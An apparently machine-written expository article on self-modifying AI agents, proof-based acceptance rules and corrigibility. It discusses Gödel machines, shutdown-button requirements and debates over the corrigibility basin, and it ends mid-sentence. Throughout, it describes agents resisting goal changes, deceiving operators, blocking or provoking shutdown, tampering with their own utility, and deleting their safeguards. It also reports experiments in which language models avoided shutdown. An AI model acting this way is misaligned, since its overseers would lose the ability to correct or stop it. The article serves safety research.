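# Self-modifying AI agents under formal constraints, and what corrigibility requires of them

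## Self-modifying agents, formal proof and the problem of correction

A self-modifying agent is a computer program that acts in an environment and can change its own code while it runs. It could repair its faults and speed itself up without waiting for a person to edit it, but it could also delete the safeguards its designers built in. To allow the repairs and prevent the deletions, some researchers have proposed letting the agent rewrite any part of itself, but only after a formal check, usually a proof, shows that certain fixed conditions will still hold. The condition they most often want to protect is that people can go on correcting the agent and switching it off.

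### Rewriting as building a successor

Suppose a program p runs until step 500 and then overwrites itself with a program q. From step 501 only q runs, so anything p computed or checked can affect later behaviour only if p left it in q's code or in memory. Researchers therefore treat the rewrite as building a successor. In the project description *seeking collaborators*, the researcher Abram Demski says that the predecessor and the successor are usually the same agent at different times, so a theory of when one agent will alter another is a theory of self-modification. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) make the idea exact by giving every program a number. An update then replaces one number with another, and a self-modifying agent is a chain p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on, of which people wrote only p₀.

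The same description covers an agent that writes a new program for a second computer. This case is a little easier because the first agent keeps running and could monitor the second, but a designer who wants every resulting machine to obey its operators has to deal with both cases.

It is hard to say exactly which changes count as self-modification. Commenters on a 2013 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that any program that stores new information changes itself in some sense, even a pocket calculator. One proposed counting only changes to the rules a program follows, not changes to the contents of its memory. Another replied that a universal machine blurs that line because it reads its instructions from memory as data. Keeping an agent's code fixed therefore provides little assurance of safety if the code carries out whatever instructions it finds in a file that the agent can edit.

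In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that if a system becomes far more capable than people by rewriting itself, its effect on the world depends entirely on whether the original agent reasoned correctly about its rewrites. They add that the original agent cannot work out in advance what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter. The original agent therefore has to reason about its successor in general terms, and a proof is one way to do that.

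### A saw with a stop button

Take a motorised saw run by a program, the controller. The saw has a stop button. Time passes in discrete steps, and at each step the controller reads the button and sets the motor for the next step. The controller may rewrite any of its code, provided that this always holds: "if the button is pressed at step t, the motor is off at step t+1". With B(t) for "the button is down at step t" and M(t) for "the motor runs at step t", the condition becomes

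∀t (B(t) → ¬M(t+1)),

or in words, for every step t, if B(t) then not M(t+1). "Every step" includes the steps during which old code is busy overwriting itself, and all the steps afterwards, whichever version happens to be running.

This formula is a constraint rather than a goal. A goal ranks outcomes, usually through a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and the agent picks whatever has the highest expected number. If the controller's utility is the number of planks cut minus 50 for each press it ignores, it will prefer a rewrite that ignores one press and cuts 60 more planks. A rewrite either satisfies a constraint or does not, and no number of extra planks makes up for a violation. However, the constraint does not affect how the agent ranks the rewrites and actions that remain. A controller can satisfy the formula by never starting the motor, or by bolting a steel shutter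 over the button so that nobody can press it.

To prove anything about the controller one needs axioms that describe the hardware. There is a model for these in the Gödel machine, a design for an agent that rewrites itself once it has proved the rewrite useful. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives an example axiom for a 64-bit processor: the register that holds the address of the current instruction goes up by one between cycle t and cycle t+1, unless it overflows or a particular bit signals a jump. The controller needs two axioms of the same form:

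- The input bit is 1 at step t exactly when the button is down at step t.
- The motor runs at step t+1 exactly when the controller wrote 1 to the motor bit at step t.

Suppose the first program writes 0 to the motor bit whenever the input bit is 1, and otherwise follows the cutting schedule. If the button is down at step t, the input bit is 1, so the program writes 0 and the motor is off at t+1. This is true for any t, so the constraint holds at every step.

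Suppose the controller considers a rewrite that reads the button only at even-numbered steps, to free time for cutting. With this rewrite, the controller would miss a press that lasts only for step 7. A press that lasts through steps 7 and 8 would stop the motor at step 9, one step late. No correct proof can exist for this rewrite, so an acceptance rule (the procedure that decides whether the agent adopts a rewrite) that requires a proof will reject it. A tester who held the button for a full second and saw the blade stop would probably have approved it.

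### Why a proof, and what a proof is

Careful testing would catch that particular fault, and engineers rely on testing for most things. The argument for something stronger is that an agent may rewrite itself many times. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, observes that if each rewrite carries an independent chance of disaster, the chances accumulate. With a risk of one in a thousand per rewrite, an agent has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rewrites unharmed. If the axioms are true, risk does not accumulate in this way across rewrites that have been proved safe.

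Yudkowsky acknowledges in the post that the formal setting is far from any realistic AI. He defends it by analogy with chess, arguing that a person who could not say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power would not yet understand the game well enough to program a limited machine. A reader objected that work on any one formal model will very likely turn out to be irrelevant because there are so many possible AI designs. This objection has some force against the programme as a forecast, but less against the specific difficulties, which arise from proof itself and will affect any agent that relies on it. Soares and Fallenstein also report that several of these difficulties arise in early attempts at reasoning with probabilities.

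The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes a formal theory as a set of axioms and rules of inference in a precisely defined language. A machine must be able to decide whether a formula is an axiom and whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A simple program can therefore check any alleged proof line by line, but finding a proof may take very long or be impossible.

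The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms cover adding one, addition, multiplication and induction: if 0 has some property, and the property passes from each number to the next, then every number has it. Induction lets a finite proof settle a claim about every step t.

A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency matters for an agent that acts on proofs because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. An agent whose acceptance rule is based on such a theory could find a proof that deleting the button check is safe.

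A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can still be unsound. If the contacts of the saw's relay weld together in the heat, the motor runs regardless of what the controller writes, and the second hardware axiom is false. The theory remains consistent and the proof still passes every mechanical check, even though the blade keeps turning. Finding the fault requires inspecting the relay, because inspecting the proofs cannot reveal it.

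### Statements about provability

An agent that checks proofs before it rewrites itself may try to build a successor that also checks proofs. To approve that successor, it needs to prove statements about proofs. Kurt Gödel showed that arithmetic can express such statements by encoding formulas and proofs as numbers.

The first step is to give every symbol a number and to combine the numbers of a formula into one. If 0 has the number 1 and = has the number 2, one possible code for the formula 0=0 is 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a code too. Checking a proof now means calculating whether x is the code of a proof of the formula with code y. Arithmetic can express any relation that a machine can decide, so there is an arithmetical formula for this one. Adding "there is a number x such that" to the front gives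 an arithmetical sentence that is true exactly when the formula coded by y has a proof.

For a theory T and a sentence φ, logicians write □φ to mean "φ is provable in T". Since programs also have numbers, T can express statements such as "program q finds a proof of φ before step 900".

The box is easy to confuse with T ⊢ φ, which also concerns provability. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) explains the difference. T ⊢ φ is a statement about T, made from outside it, that a proof of φ exists. □φ is a sentence in the language of T, so it can appear in T's proofs, and T may or may not be able to prove it. If T ⊢ φ, then also T ⊢ □φ, because checking an actual proof is a calculation that can be carried out in T. If T is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ, but Löb's theorem severely limits when T can prove it.

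Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is the basic limit: a consistent formal theory that contains enough elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. In symbols, let ⊥ stand for a fixed contradiction such as 0=1. The sentence ¬□⊥, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses to write the theorem, then means "T does not prove a contradiction", and

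if T ⊬ ⊥, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥,

where ⊬ means "does not prove".

This result gives no reason to suspect that T is inconsistent, and it does not rule out establishing T's consistency by other means. For example, adding ¬□⊥ to T as an axiom gives a theory that trivially proves T's consistency but cannot prove its own. Adding the opposite axiom, □⊥, also gives a consistent theory, because T cannot refute □⊥. That theory falsely asserts that T proves a contradiction, so it is a purely arithmetical example of a theory that is consistent but not sound.

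The theorem does not affect the short proof about the saw, which concerned a program that reads a bit and writes a bit. It becomes a problem when the successor itself acts on proofs. The first agent would like to argue that its own theory is trustworthy and that the successor uses the same theory, so the successor's conclusions are trustworthy too. But the first premise includes the claim that the theory is consistent, which the theory cannot prove.

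### Why correction needs special attention

An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and passes this property on to its successors. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) explain why an agent that maximises a utility function will not normally be corrigible. Suppose the controller maximises the number of planks, and the operators decide they would rather have fewer planks and less noise. The controller may understand what they intended, but it evaluates the proposed change with its current utility function. That function ranks a future with fewer planks lower, so the controller prefers to avoid the change even if it has no survival instinct.

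Simple machines do not resist shutdown because they have no way to. Soares and colleagues argue that the problem arises in agents capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the people near it, or building new agents that have no button. A controller allowed to rewrite any of its code can disable the shutdown code directly. Requiring proof that each rewrite satisfies a constraint removes that option, but the controller can still block the button with a steel shutter.

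Soares and colleagues distrust designs that give an agent a reason to resist correction and then try to block each way of resisting, since a capable agent may find one that nobody thought of. They would rather build an agent with no such reason. That aim is hard to dispute, but the agent would still need constraints. A careless rewrite could make its incentives harmful, so something has to decide which rewrites are allowed.

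Reliable self-modification and acceptance of correction have partly separate histories. Schmidhuber published the first version of the Gödel machine paper in September 2003, with the aim of optimal problem solving. In the early 2010s the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, took up self-modification as a safety problem. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff developed their work on successors there, with workshops in November 2012 and April 2013. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), an announcement from October, presented corrigibility as a new problem area. *New report* (2015) followed in January with a study of how an initial agent can reason reliably about its future versions. Interest has revived recently. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) returned to the question of when agents keep their properties over time, this time for agents that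 maximise expected utility. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a set of values meant to keep an agent corrigible even as it replicates itself. Levine's invitation to mathematicians dates from September 2026, and the paper by Moser and colleagues from October 2026.

### What a builder has to show

Each of the following needs an argument before anyone can say that the controller, or a far more capable agent of the same kind, will stay correctable.

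1. The formal constraint captures what the operators need. The formula for the saw, as the shutter shows, does not.
2. The axioms are true of the actual machine and its surroundings. This takes engineering evidence, because a proof inside the theory can only assume it.
3. The first program satisfies the constraint.
4. The acceptance rule adopts a rewrite only if the constraint will still hold, and no other path exists by which the code can change. The rule is itself code, so a rewrite may alter or remove it.
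5. Each successor's acceptance rule deserves the same trust as the first. A second version might obey the button faithfully and yet accept any rewrite at all, in which case the third version may ignore the button. So the property to hand down is "satisfies the constraint, and gives way only to programs that have this same property". If p₀ has it, and each version passes it to the next, induction covers the whole chain. Gödel's theorem interferes with proving that second condition when successors rely on proofs.
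6. No version, judging by its own utility function, gains by preventing a press of the button, by provoking one, or by misleading the operators.
7. The acceptance rule lets some useful rewrites through. A rule that rejects everything is perfectly safe and leaves an agent that never improves, which is why Moser and colleagues count a missed improvement as a failure of the rule, just as they do a bad rewrite accepted.

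## What corrigibility requires of an agent that can rewrite itself

The formula for the saw still allows the controller to bolt a shutter over the button, so a designer who wants a better constraint has to start from what the operators need. Soares and colleagues published two lists of these needs in 2015, a general one and a more exact one for an agent with a shutdown button. Later papers still use these lists but disagree about which entries matter.

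### The requirements of 2015

On the general list, a corrigible agent does at least four things.

1. It puts up with its operators' attempts to change it or switch it off, and ideally helps. When a technician comes to install a slower cutting schedule, the saw's controller lets her.
2. It does not deceive or manipulate them. The controller does not understate its noise so that the technician stays at home.
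3. It repairs safety equipment that breaks, or at least reports the fault. If sawdust jams the stop button, the controller tells someone, even though a jammed button means more planks.
4. It stays correctable through every rewrite, and builds new agents only if they are corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues say that corrigible behaviour involves at least these four things, but they are not sure what else it involves. A proof that an agent does all four would therefore not yet prove it corrigible.

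They then study the shutdown button as a small version of the whole problem, because switching a machine off is the crudest way to correct it. They assume the operators have written one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function that meets five requirements.

| What the combined utility function must do | How the saw's controller could fail |
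|---|---|
| Reward shutting down once someone presses the button | It finishes the plank first |
| Give no reason to prevent a press | It bolts a shutter over the button |
| Give no reason to cause a press | It throws splinters until a worker hits the button |
| Give a reason to build successors and helpers only if they obey the button too | It programs a loading arm that goes on feeding planks |
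| Otherwise, pursue the normal goal | It never starts the motor |

The ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed guards against deliberate damage. If being shut down scores highly enough and the agent cannot reach the button itself, it may do damage to make somebody press it.

The saw's formula covers only the top row. The next two rows concern the controller's reasons, which a formula about buttons and motors cannot express. A controller that would block the button if it had a shutter leaves the same record of motor states as one with no wish to block anything.

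Even the requirement in the top row is harder to meet when the agent does more than run a motor. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is ordered to shut down while putting up a building. Dropping the controls of its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the half-finished structure apart could keep parts of the agent running for days. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises two requirements that Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt later added. The agent should keep people informed enough to know when to ask for a shutdown, and the shutdown itself should do no harm.

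### Handing the property on

For an agent that can rewrite itself, every other requirement on the lists depends on the one about successors. That requirement matters even if the agent never rewrites itself, because it may build other agents. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal by Stuart Russell and Patrick LaVictoire, describes an automated scientist spread over several computers. It shuts down when its operators tell it to, but the helper programs it created keep running the laboratories with nothing controlling them.

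One could try to extend the saw's formula to cover such cases:

∀i ∀t (B(t) → ¬Mᵢ(t+1)),

where Mᵢ(t) means that machine i runs at step t, and i ranges over every machine that the controller or its successors ever build. The designers cannot list these machines in advance, so they need a definition of "build", and it is not obvious where that should stop. A relay with a timer that keeps the motor powered for ten minutes is hardly an agent, yet it defeats the button as well as a disobedient program would. A definition that covers only software would miss it.

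It is also unclear how much effort the agent should put into this. Soares and colleagues point out that the requirement about successors conflicts with the requirement to pursue the normal goal otherwise. An agent that gave the first requirement absolute priority would use its resources to check and recheck that it could still shut down. Utility indifference, the main proposal they examined, errs the other way, because the agent will not accept the slightest inconvenience to make a new machine obey the button.

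More recent designs also tend to need something extra to handle successors. *Corrigibility Transformation* meets the other four requirements directly but needs an extension for this one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has one theorem for a single round of interaction and another for agents that spawn copies. The second theorem limits the probability of a violation but does not rule violations out.

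### Why an ordinary goal-seeker resists correction

The controller judges any new goal by its present one, which counts only planks. Suppose it expects to cut 1,000 planks this month with that goal, but only 700 if the operators install one that also counts noise. It will then act to prevent the change as long as doing so reduces its output by fewer than 300 planks.

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly every intelligent system would protect its goals for this reason. Soares and colleagues add that the same reason gives the agent a motive to deceive its operators. If they wanted it to have a different goal, the agent gains by letting them believe it already has that goal, perhaps until it is strong enough to refuse correction. A penalty for deception doesn't remove this motive, and the agent can look for a trick that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

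Another repair is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it treats the operators' reactions as evidence. This helps with some changes, but not when the mistake lies in the instructions for learning the goal. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect it to respond to their complaints. The agent studies whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and resists anyone who tries to stop it drugging them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two conditions for uncertainty to produce deference. The agent must be uncertain to the right degree, and it must regard people's interventions as reasonably rational signs of the goal.

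A good goal does not guarantee corrigibility either. In another of Russell and LaVictoire's examples, a robot that has learned to relieve human suffering ignores its operators' latest order because it has decided to travel to a humanitarian crisis abroad.

### Three ways of valuing the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned Omohundro's informal argument into theorems and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

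In their model, each action has two parts. One part affects the world, such as starting the motor. The other selects the agent's policy for the next step. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. In a variant, the agent selects its next utility function instead. The environment then returns an observation. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and utility k steps ahead is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The total therefore cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 if γ = 0.9. The agent can make any rewrite at any time. Its utility depends only on events in the world, so a rewrite is neither good nor bad in itself.

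Let h′ be the history after the present step, E an expected value, and V the value of continuing with the policy written above it. The agents differ in how they value an action:

- Hedonistic: E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV^π(h′)]
- Ignorant: E[uₜ(h′) + γV^π(h′)]
- Realistic: E[uₜ(h′) + γV^πₜ₊₁(h′)]

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents score every future step with their present utility function, but they predict their later actions differently. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy π will choose them, whereas the realistic agent uses the policy πₜ₊₁ that it is about to install.

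The hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and sends a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. It no longer needs to win at chess, only to prevent anyone from reversing the change. In the worst case, such an agent pursues only its own survival and is hard to stop, but it might instead be indifferent to being shut down.

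The ignorant agent gives every rewrite the same value. Suppose the saw's controller considers replacing its cutting routine with one that never starts the motor. It forecasts the month's output as if the old routine would still be running, so it still expects 1,000 planks and has no reason to make or avoid the replacement.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the realistic agent keeps its original goals. If its initial policy is optimal by the realistic formula, then every policy it later installs chooses actions that are equally good by the original utility function. The proof, by induction, assumes that the policy at step t still chooses optimally and that the agent is considering a successor that would act worse after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, installing this successor has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the original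 policy, so an optimal policy would not choose it. The theorem still allows harmless rewrites, such as a faster routine that makes the same decisions, and it covers only situations that the agent reaches.

The theorem does not rule out the agent interfering with its inputs. A realistic chess program will not change its utility function, but it might tamper with the program that reports who won.

A realistic agent's tendency to preserve its goals can work against corrigibility or support it. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to modification as this agent's main risk. If the designers got the first utility function wrong and want to replace it, the agent will resist. This is an argument and not a theorem, because their model contains no operators who could change the agent from outside, but it follows from the same way of valuing the future. Hedonistic and ignorant agents don't solve the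 problem, since an agent that may discard any goal may also discard a goal of obeying its operators. Realistic valuation would preserve such a goal if someone wrote it correctly into the first utility function, but nobody had managed to do that by 2016.

### What small errors do

The realistic agent in that theorem always picks the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model but lets the agent make mistakes, and finds that one kind of mistake can grow exponentially as the agent rewrites itself.

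Their agent chooses slightly worse than optimally, so that its expected total falls short of the best possible total by at most ε. They compared the version running at step t with the original policy in the same situation. On average, the later version can be worse by as much as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1−γ)).

The decline happens because the agent discounts future losses. A loss of size δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ when judged from the first step, so an agent that may lose ε in total can install a successor that loses ε/γᵗ⁻¹ at step t. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 by step 23 and reaches 10, all the value available, by step 67. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster.

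Other errors do not grow. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers, however often it rewrites itself. Wrong beliefs about the world and a wrong discount factor also cause bounded losses. Such an agent acts correctly on slightly wrong information and will not install a successor that looks worse according to that information.

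These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this way. They also assume that no operator ever corrects the agent, and they present the result partly as a reason to work on corrigibility. The result weakens the hope that an agent's attachment to its goal will preserve a safety property, since every real agent makes some bad choices. A constraint that begins "for every step t" has the advantage of not discounting later steps, so a violation at step 10,000 counts as much as one at step 1.

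### A constraint that outlives its designers' mistakes

However, making the formula permanent can also prevent the operators from correcting it. Suppose they discover in the second month that stopping the blade in the middle of a cut sometimes throws the plank back at the worker. It would be safer to draw the blade out first and stop the motor a second later, but this violates the original formula. An acceptance rule that enforces the formula against everyone will reject the operators' repair just as it would reject sabotage by the controller.

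If the operators can change the formula, the agent must be able to tell their changes from its own. *Corrigibility Transformation* defines a corrigible goal as one that allows changes "requested through designated channels". For the saw, the channel might be updates signed with the operators' cryptographic key. The controller could not forge these updates unless it had access to the key.

A valid signature does not show that the operator signed freely. Under MIRI's proposal, the agent must check both that the command comes from an authorised person and that nobody is coercing that person. This guards against coerced commands, but an agent that may refuse orders given under duress also gets to decide what counts as duress. If it would rather keep cutting, it has a motive to find coercion where there is none.

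Manipulation is even harder to catch. If the controller sends false noise readings and the operators relax the formula as a result, checks on the channel will find nothing wrong, because the right people willingly signed the change through the right channel. An editable constraint is therefore of little use unless the controller also obeys the ban on deception in the 2015 list.

A designer can reduce the problem by freezing only the channel and leaving everything else open to change. But operators leave and keys leak, so even the list of authorised people will eventually need updating, and somebody must have the authority to update it.

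The same conflict appears in public arguments about AI. The blog post *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* responds to the complaint that critics fault an AI either way, calling it dangerous if it resists changes to its values and easily corrupted if it accepts them. The post replies that researchers had spent almost a decade asking for AIs that accept such changes. This answers the charge that they made up the demand afterwards, but an AI that accepts changes still needs protection from changes made by the wrong people.

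### Would a nearly corrigible agent repair itself?

Paul Christiano (2017), an AI alignment researcher, disputes the view suggested so far, that corrigibility is fragile and designers must specify it exactly and then protect it from every rewrite. In a post also titled *Corrigibility*, he uses the word more broadly, to mean that an agent helps its overseer find and correct mistakes, stay informed and remain in control.

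Christiano describes an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. The overseer prefers that the agent switch off when told to, so it does, without needing finely balanced incentives. Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals does not apply in its usual form, because the overseer also has preferences about whether the agent does this. The agent also does not need a very accurate picture of human values, since it can easily predict that people want the off button to work and do not want to be lied to.

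Christiano argues that an ordinary agent builds successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent instead wants successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve, so successive versions should become more corrigible. Christiano calls the region where this happens a basin of attraction. He compares the agent to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a stumble does little harm.

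This goes well beyond the result for agents with a slightly wrong utility function, whose error stays bounded but does not shrink. If Christiano is right, a designer could accept an imperfect first program as long as it starts inside the basin. He acknowledges that the argument is "not at all formal", that some small changes to a mind could still push it out of the basin, and that corrigibility learned from examples can fail as any learned behaviour can. An acceptance rule that requires proofs cannot use the argument as it stands, because the argument supplies no formula to prove.

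In *0. CAST*, Max Harms (2024) accepts that a nearly corrigible agent would help people make it more corrigible, but denies that corrigibility will emerge by itself from training an agent to satisfy people's immediate preferences. Harms wants designers to make corrigibility the agent's only goal.

Jeremy Gillen (2025) raises a more damaging objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*. He thinks that testing and repair will quickly remove the visible flaws and then stop making progress. He compares the task to building the first cargo ship of its kind with only a lake for testing. Leaks and drag show up on the lake, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The equivalent for an AI is its state after ten large research projects, during which it has redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its motives. An agent might defer to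 people out of something like habit, then drop the habit after examining it. Until then, even an agent that is willing to help can't report the flaw, because it doesn't know about it.

A commenter asked why there should be no middle stage in which the agent notices a problem developing and tells someone. People who lose their religion, for instance, often do so gradually. Gillen agreed that this can happen but expects many such changes to be quick or hard to notice, even from the inside. He concludes that the approach is "near guaranteed to fail" by listing possible hidden flaws and estimating how many there are, and he admits that this method could mislead him in either direction.

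Christiano and Gillen disagree mainly about where the first program's errors are likely to be. If the agent truly wants what its overseer wants and is only mistaken about what that is, Christiano's argument works, because better information brings the agent closer to what the overseer wants. If the agent wants this only shallowly, more thought may take it further away. Behaviour in tests may look the same in both cases, which favours Gillen's caution, at least for agents that will rewrite themselves extensively.

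### A narrower requirement

Some recent work requires much less than the 2015 lists. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing current AI agents, defines the shutdown problem as building useful agents that do not resist being shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) goes further by setting aside deception, the repair of safety equipment and the preservation of correctability. He keeps three conditions: the agent shuts down on request in specified circumstances, does not try to prevent such requests then, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He also drops the ban on causing a shutdown, because an agent about to do terrible harm ought to encourage people to stop it. He then limits the specified circumstances to those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final.

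Thorstad narrows the problem to catastrophic cases because only those matter to the argument he is examining. People who doubt that AI threatens human survival often say that someone could switch a dangerous system off, and the usual answer is that this would be difficult. He finds the evidence for difficulty in catastrophic cases weak. Self-preservation may serve many goals, but an agent can have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would ruin many of them.

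He also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Thorstad objects that nothing serious was at stake, that the experiment used a single task, and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply.

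His most useful point is that a request can change which option an agent prefers. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a controller might prefer running to stopping, yet prefer stopping once an operator has asked, either because the request is a sign of danger or because the controller cares about respecting requests. The plank calculation left out this possibility, which depends on the controller caring about more than planks. Its designers would have to ensure that it does.

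Thorstad also worries about what he calls a safety tax, the usefulness an agent loses under some designs that prevent resistance. One recent design trains agents to be neutral about how long they run, and in some settings these agents can forgo an unlimited amount of value. Designers may be accepting such losses to prevent a problem they have misdiagnosed.

For an acceptance rule, the narrower requirement is not obviously easier. Write R(t) for "the operators request a shutdown at step t" and C(t) for "carrying on at step t would lead to an existential catastrophe". The constraint on the motor becomes

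∀t (C(t) ∧ R(t) → ¬M(t+1)).

This is a weaker condition than obedience to every request, but it requires someone to define C in a formal language, which is far harder than defining "the button is down". It may be more practical to prove obedience to every request, since that implies the weaker formula and doesn't require defining C.

Self-modification also makes part of what Thorstad set aside relevant again. A controller might install a new program when nobody has asked it to stop and there is no apparent danger. If a dangerous moment comes a year later, the program then running will determine whether the controller obeys. So even the narrow requirement can hold for a chain of programs only if each of those uneventful rewrites preserved it.

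## Writing the rule that accepts or rejects a rewrite

The controller needs a rule for deciding whether a new program may take over the saw. One rule requires proof that the new program will do better than the old one. Another requires proof that it will do no worse than a safe default, and a third requires only proof that it will satisfy the constraint. The choice of rule affects safety and also the operators' ability to correct the controller, because changes they want may have to pass the same rule.

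### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Schmidhuber divides its initial software into two parts that run side by side. One searches for proofs, while the other acts in the world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. In the saw, the acting part would schedule cuts and read the stop button, while the proof searcher used the spare processor time.

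The searcher starts from six groups of axioms, which describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, how the environment responds, the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability, the initial contents of memory, and the utility function. The initial contents of memory include the software itself. This is not circular, because a program can contain the means to print its own text.

Schmidhuber's standard utility function is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life:

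u(s, Env) = E_μ[ Σ r(τ) | s, Env ]

Here s is the whole state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, and r(τ) is the reward at step τ. The sum runs from the present step to the last step, T. The distribution μ gives the probabilities of the environment's responses, and the machine may have only a rough estimate of it.

A rewrite happens as follows.

1. The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques. A proof technique writes a candidate program, the switchprog, and builds a proof line by line. It can add only axioms, correct inferences and direct readings of memory, so an invalid step cannot get in.
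2. A routine named check tests whether the last line is a target theorem. This is a statement about some future step t₁: u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]. The switchbit is a single bit of memory. Setting it to 1 means handing control to the switchprog, and leaving it at 0 means carrying on as before, with the search still running.
3. If enough time remains before t₁, check sets the bit to 1 and waits for t₁ to pass. If the proof came too late, the old software carries on.
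4. Control passes to the switchprog, which may overwrite all of the software, including the searcher and check. Only parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock, are out of its reach.

The searcher gives each proof technique a share of time that shrinks with the technique's length. In phase i it runs every technique with probability P of at least 2⁻ⁱ, for at most 2ⁱP steps. A technique with P = 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 1,024 steps in phase 13. Schmidhuber proves that this takes at most a constant factor longer than running only the right technique, but the constant is 1/P. If the language has 16 instructions, a technique 25 instructions long has P = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes the factor about 10³⁰. The machine may later find a faster searcher, but it has to use the slow one to find its first proof. Systems that borrow the Gödel machine's name, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use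 benchmark tests instead of proofs.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent. Under these assumptions, whenever the machine rewrites itself because it has proved a target theorem, starting the switchprog (the program that carries out the rewrite) has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative.

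The argument depends on "carrying on as before" including whatever the searcher might find later. Suppose the controller has found a planner that would cut 1,040 planks this month, while the present one would cut 1,000. If the searcher would find a still better planner tomorrow, bringing the month's total to 1,060, then waiting is worth 1,060, so the target theorem for the first planner is false and the controller should wait. The theorem is true only if waiting is worth less than 1,040, counting everything the searcher might yet find. A true theorem therefore means the controller has no reason to wait for a later candidate, even though the theorem names only one planner.

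The same reasoning applies to later rewrites. Utility covers the rest of the machine's life, so a rewrite that led to a ruinous second one would itself score badly. In a lecture published as Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, Schmidhuber calls this the main point of the self-referential design. He is right about what a true target theorem implies, but the machine still has to prove one, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle when the successor also acts on proofs.

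Consistency is also too weak an assumption, because a consistent but unsound theory could prove a false target theorem. The argument requires the axioms to be sound, at least for target theorems.

"Globally optimal" also has a limited meaning here. The theorem compares the switchprog only with what this searcher would otherwise go on to do, so an excellent rewrite that the searcher never finds does not count. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and that some environments allow no target theorem. He does not expect this to matter much for ordinary improvements. For example, proving that a subroutine should run twice as fast may not require calculating the exact utility of either version.

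The important point for safety is that the machine can change or delete any part of its software if doing so increases utility. Schmidhuber gives the example of a task that rewards repeating one simple action forever, as fast as possible. On such a task, the machine may delete its proof searcher, along with the rule that was supposed to vet later changes.

### A trusted fallback and an untrusted suggester

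*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simpler design that compares each proposal with a default action. The agent makes one observation o and takes one action a. The action may include a rewrite, because it covers both the agent's external behavior and its subsequent internal state.

The agent has a fallback policy π, which gives a default action π(o) for every observation. It also has a suggester, a clever program that nobody fully trusts. The suggester returns either an error or an action a with a formal proof, in a theory T, of

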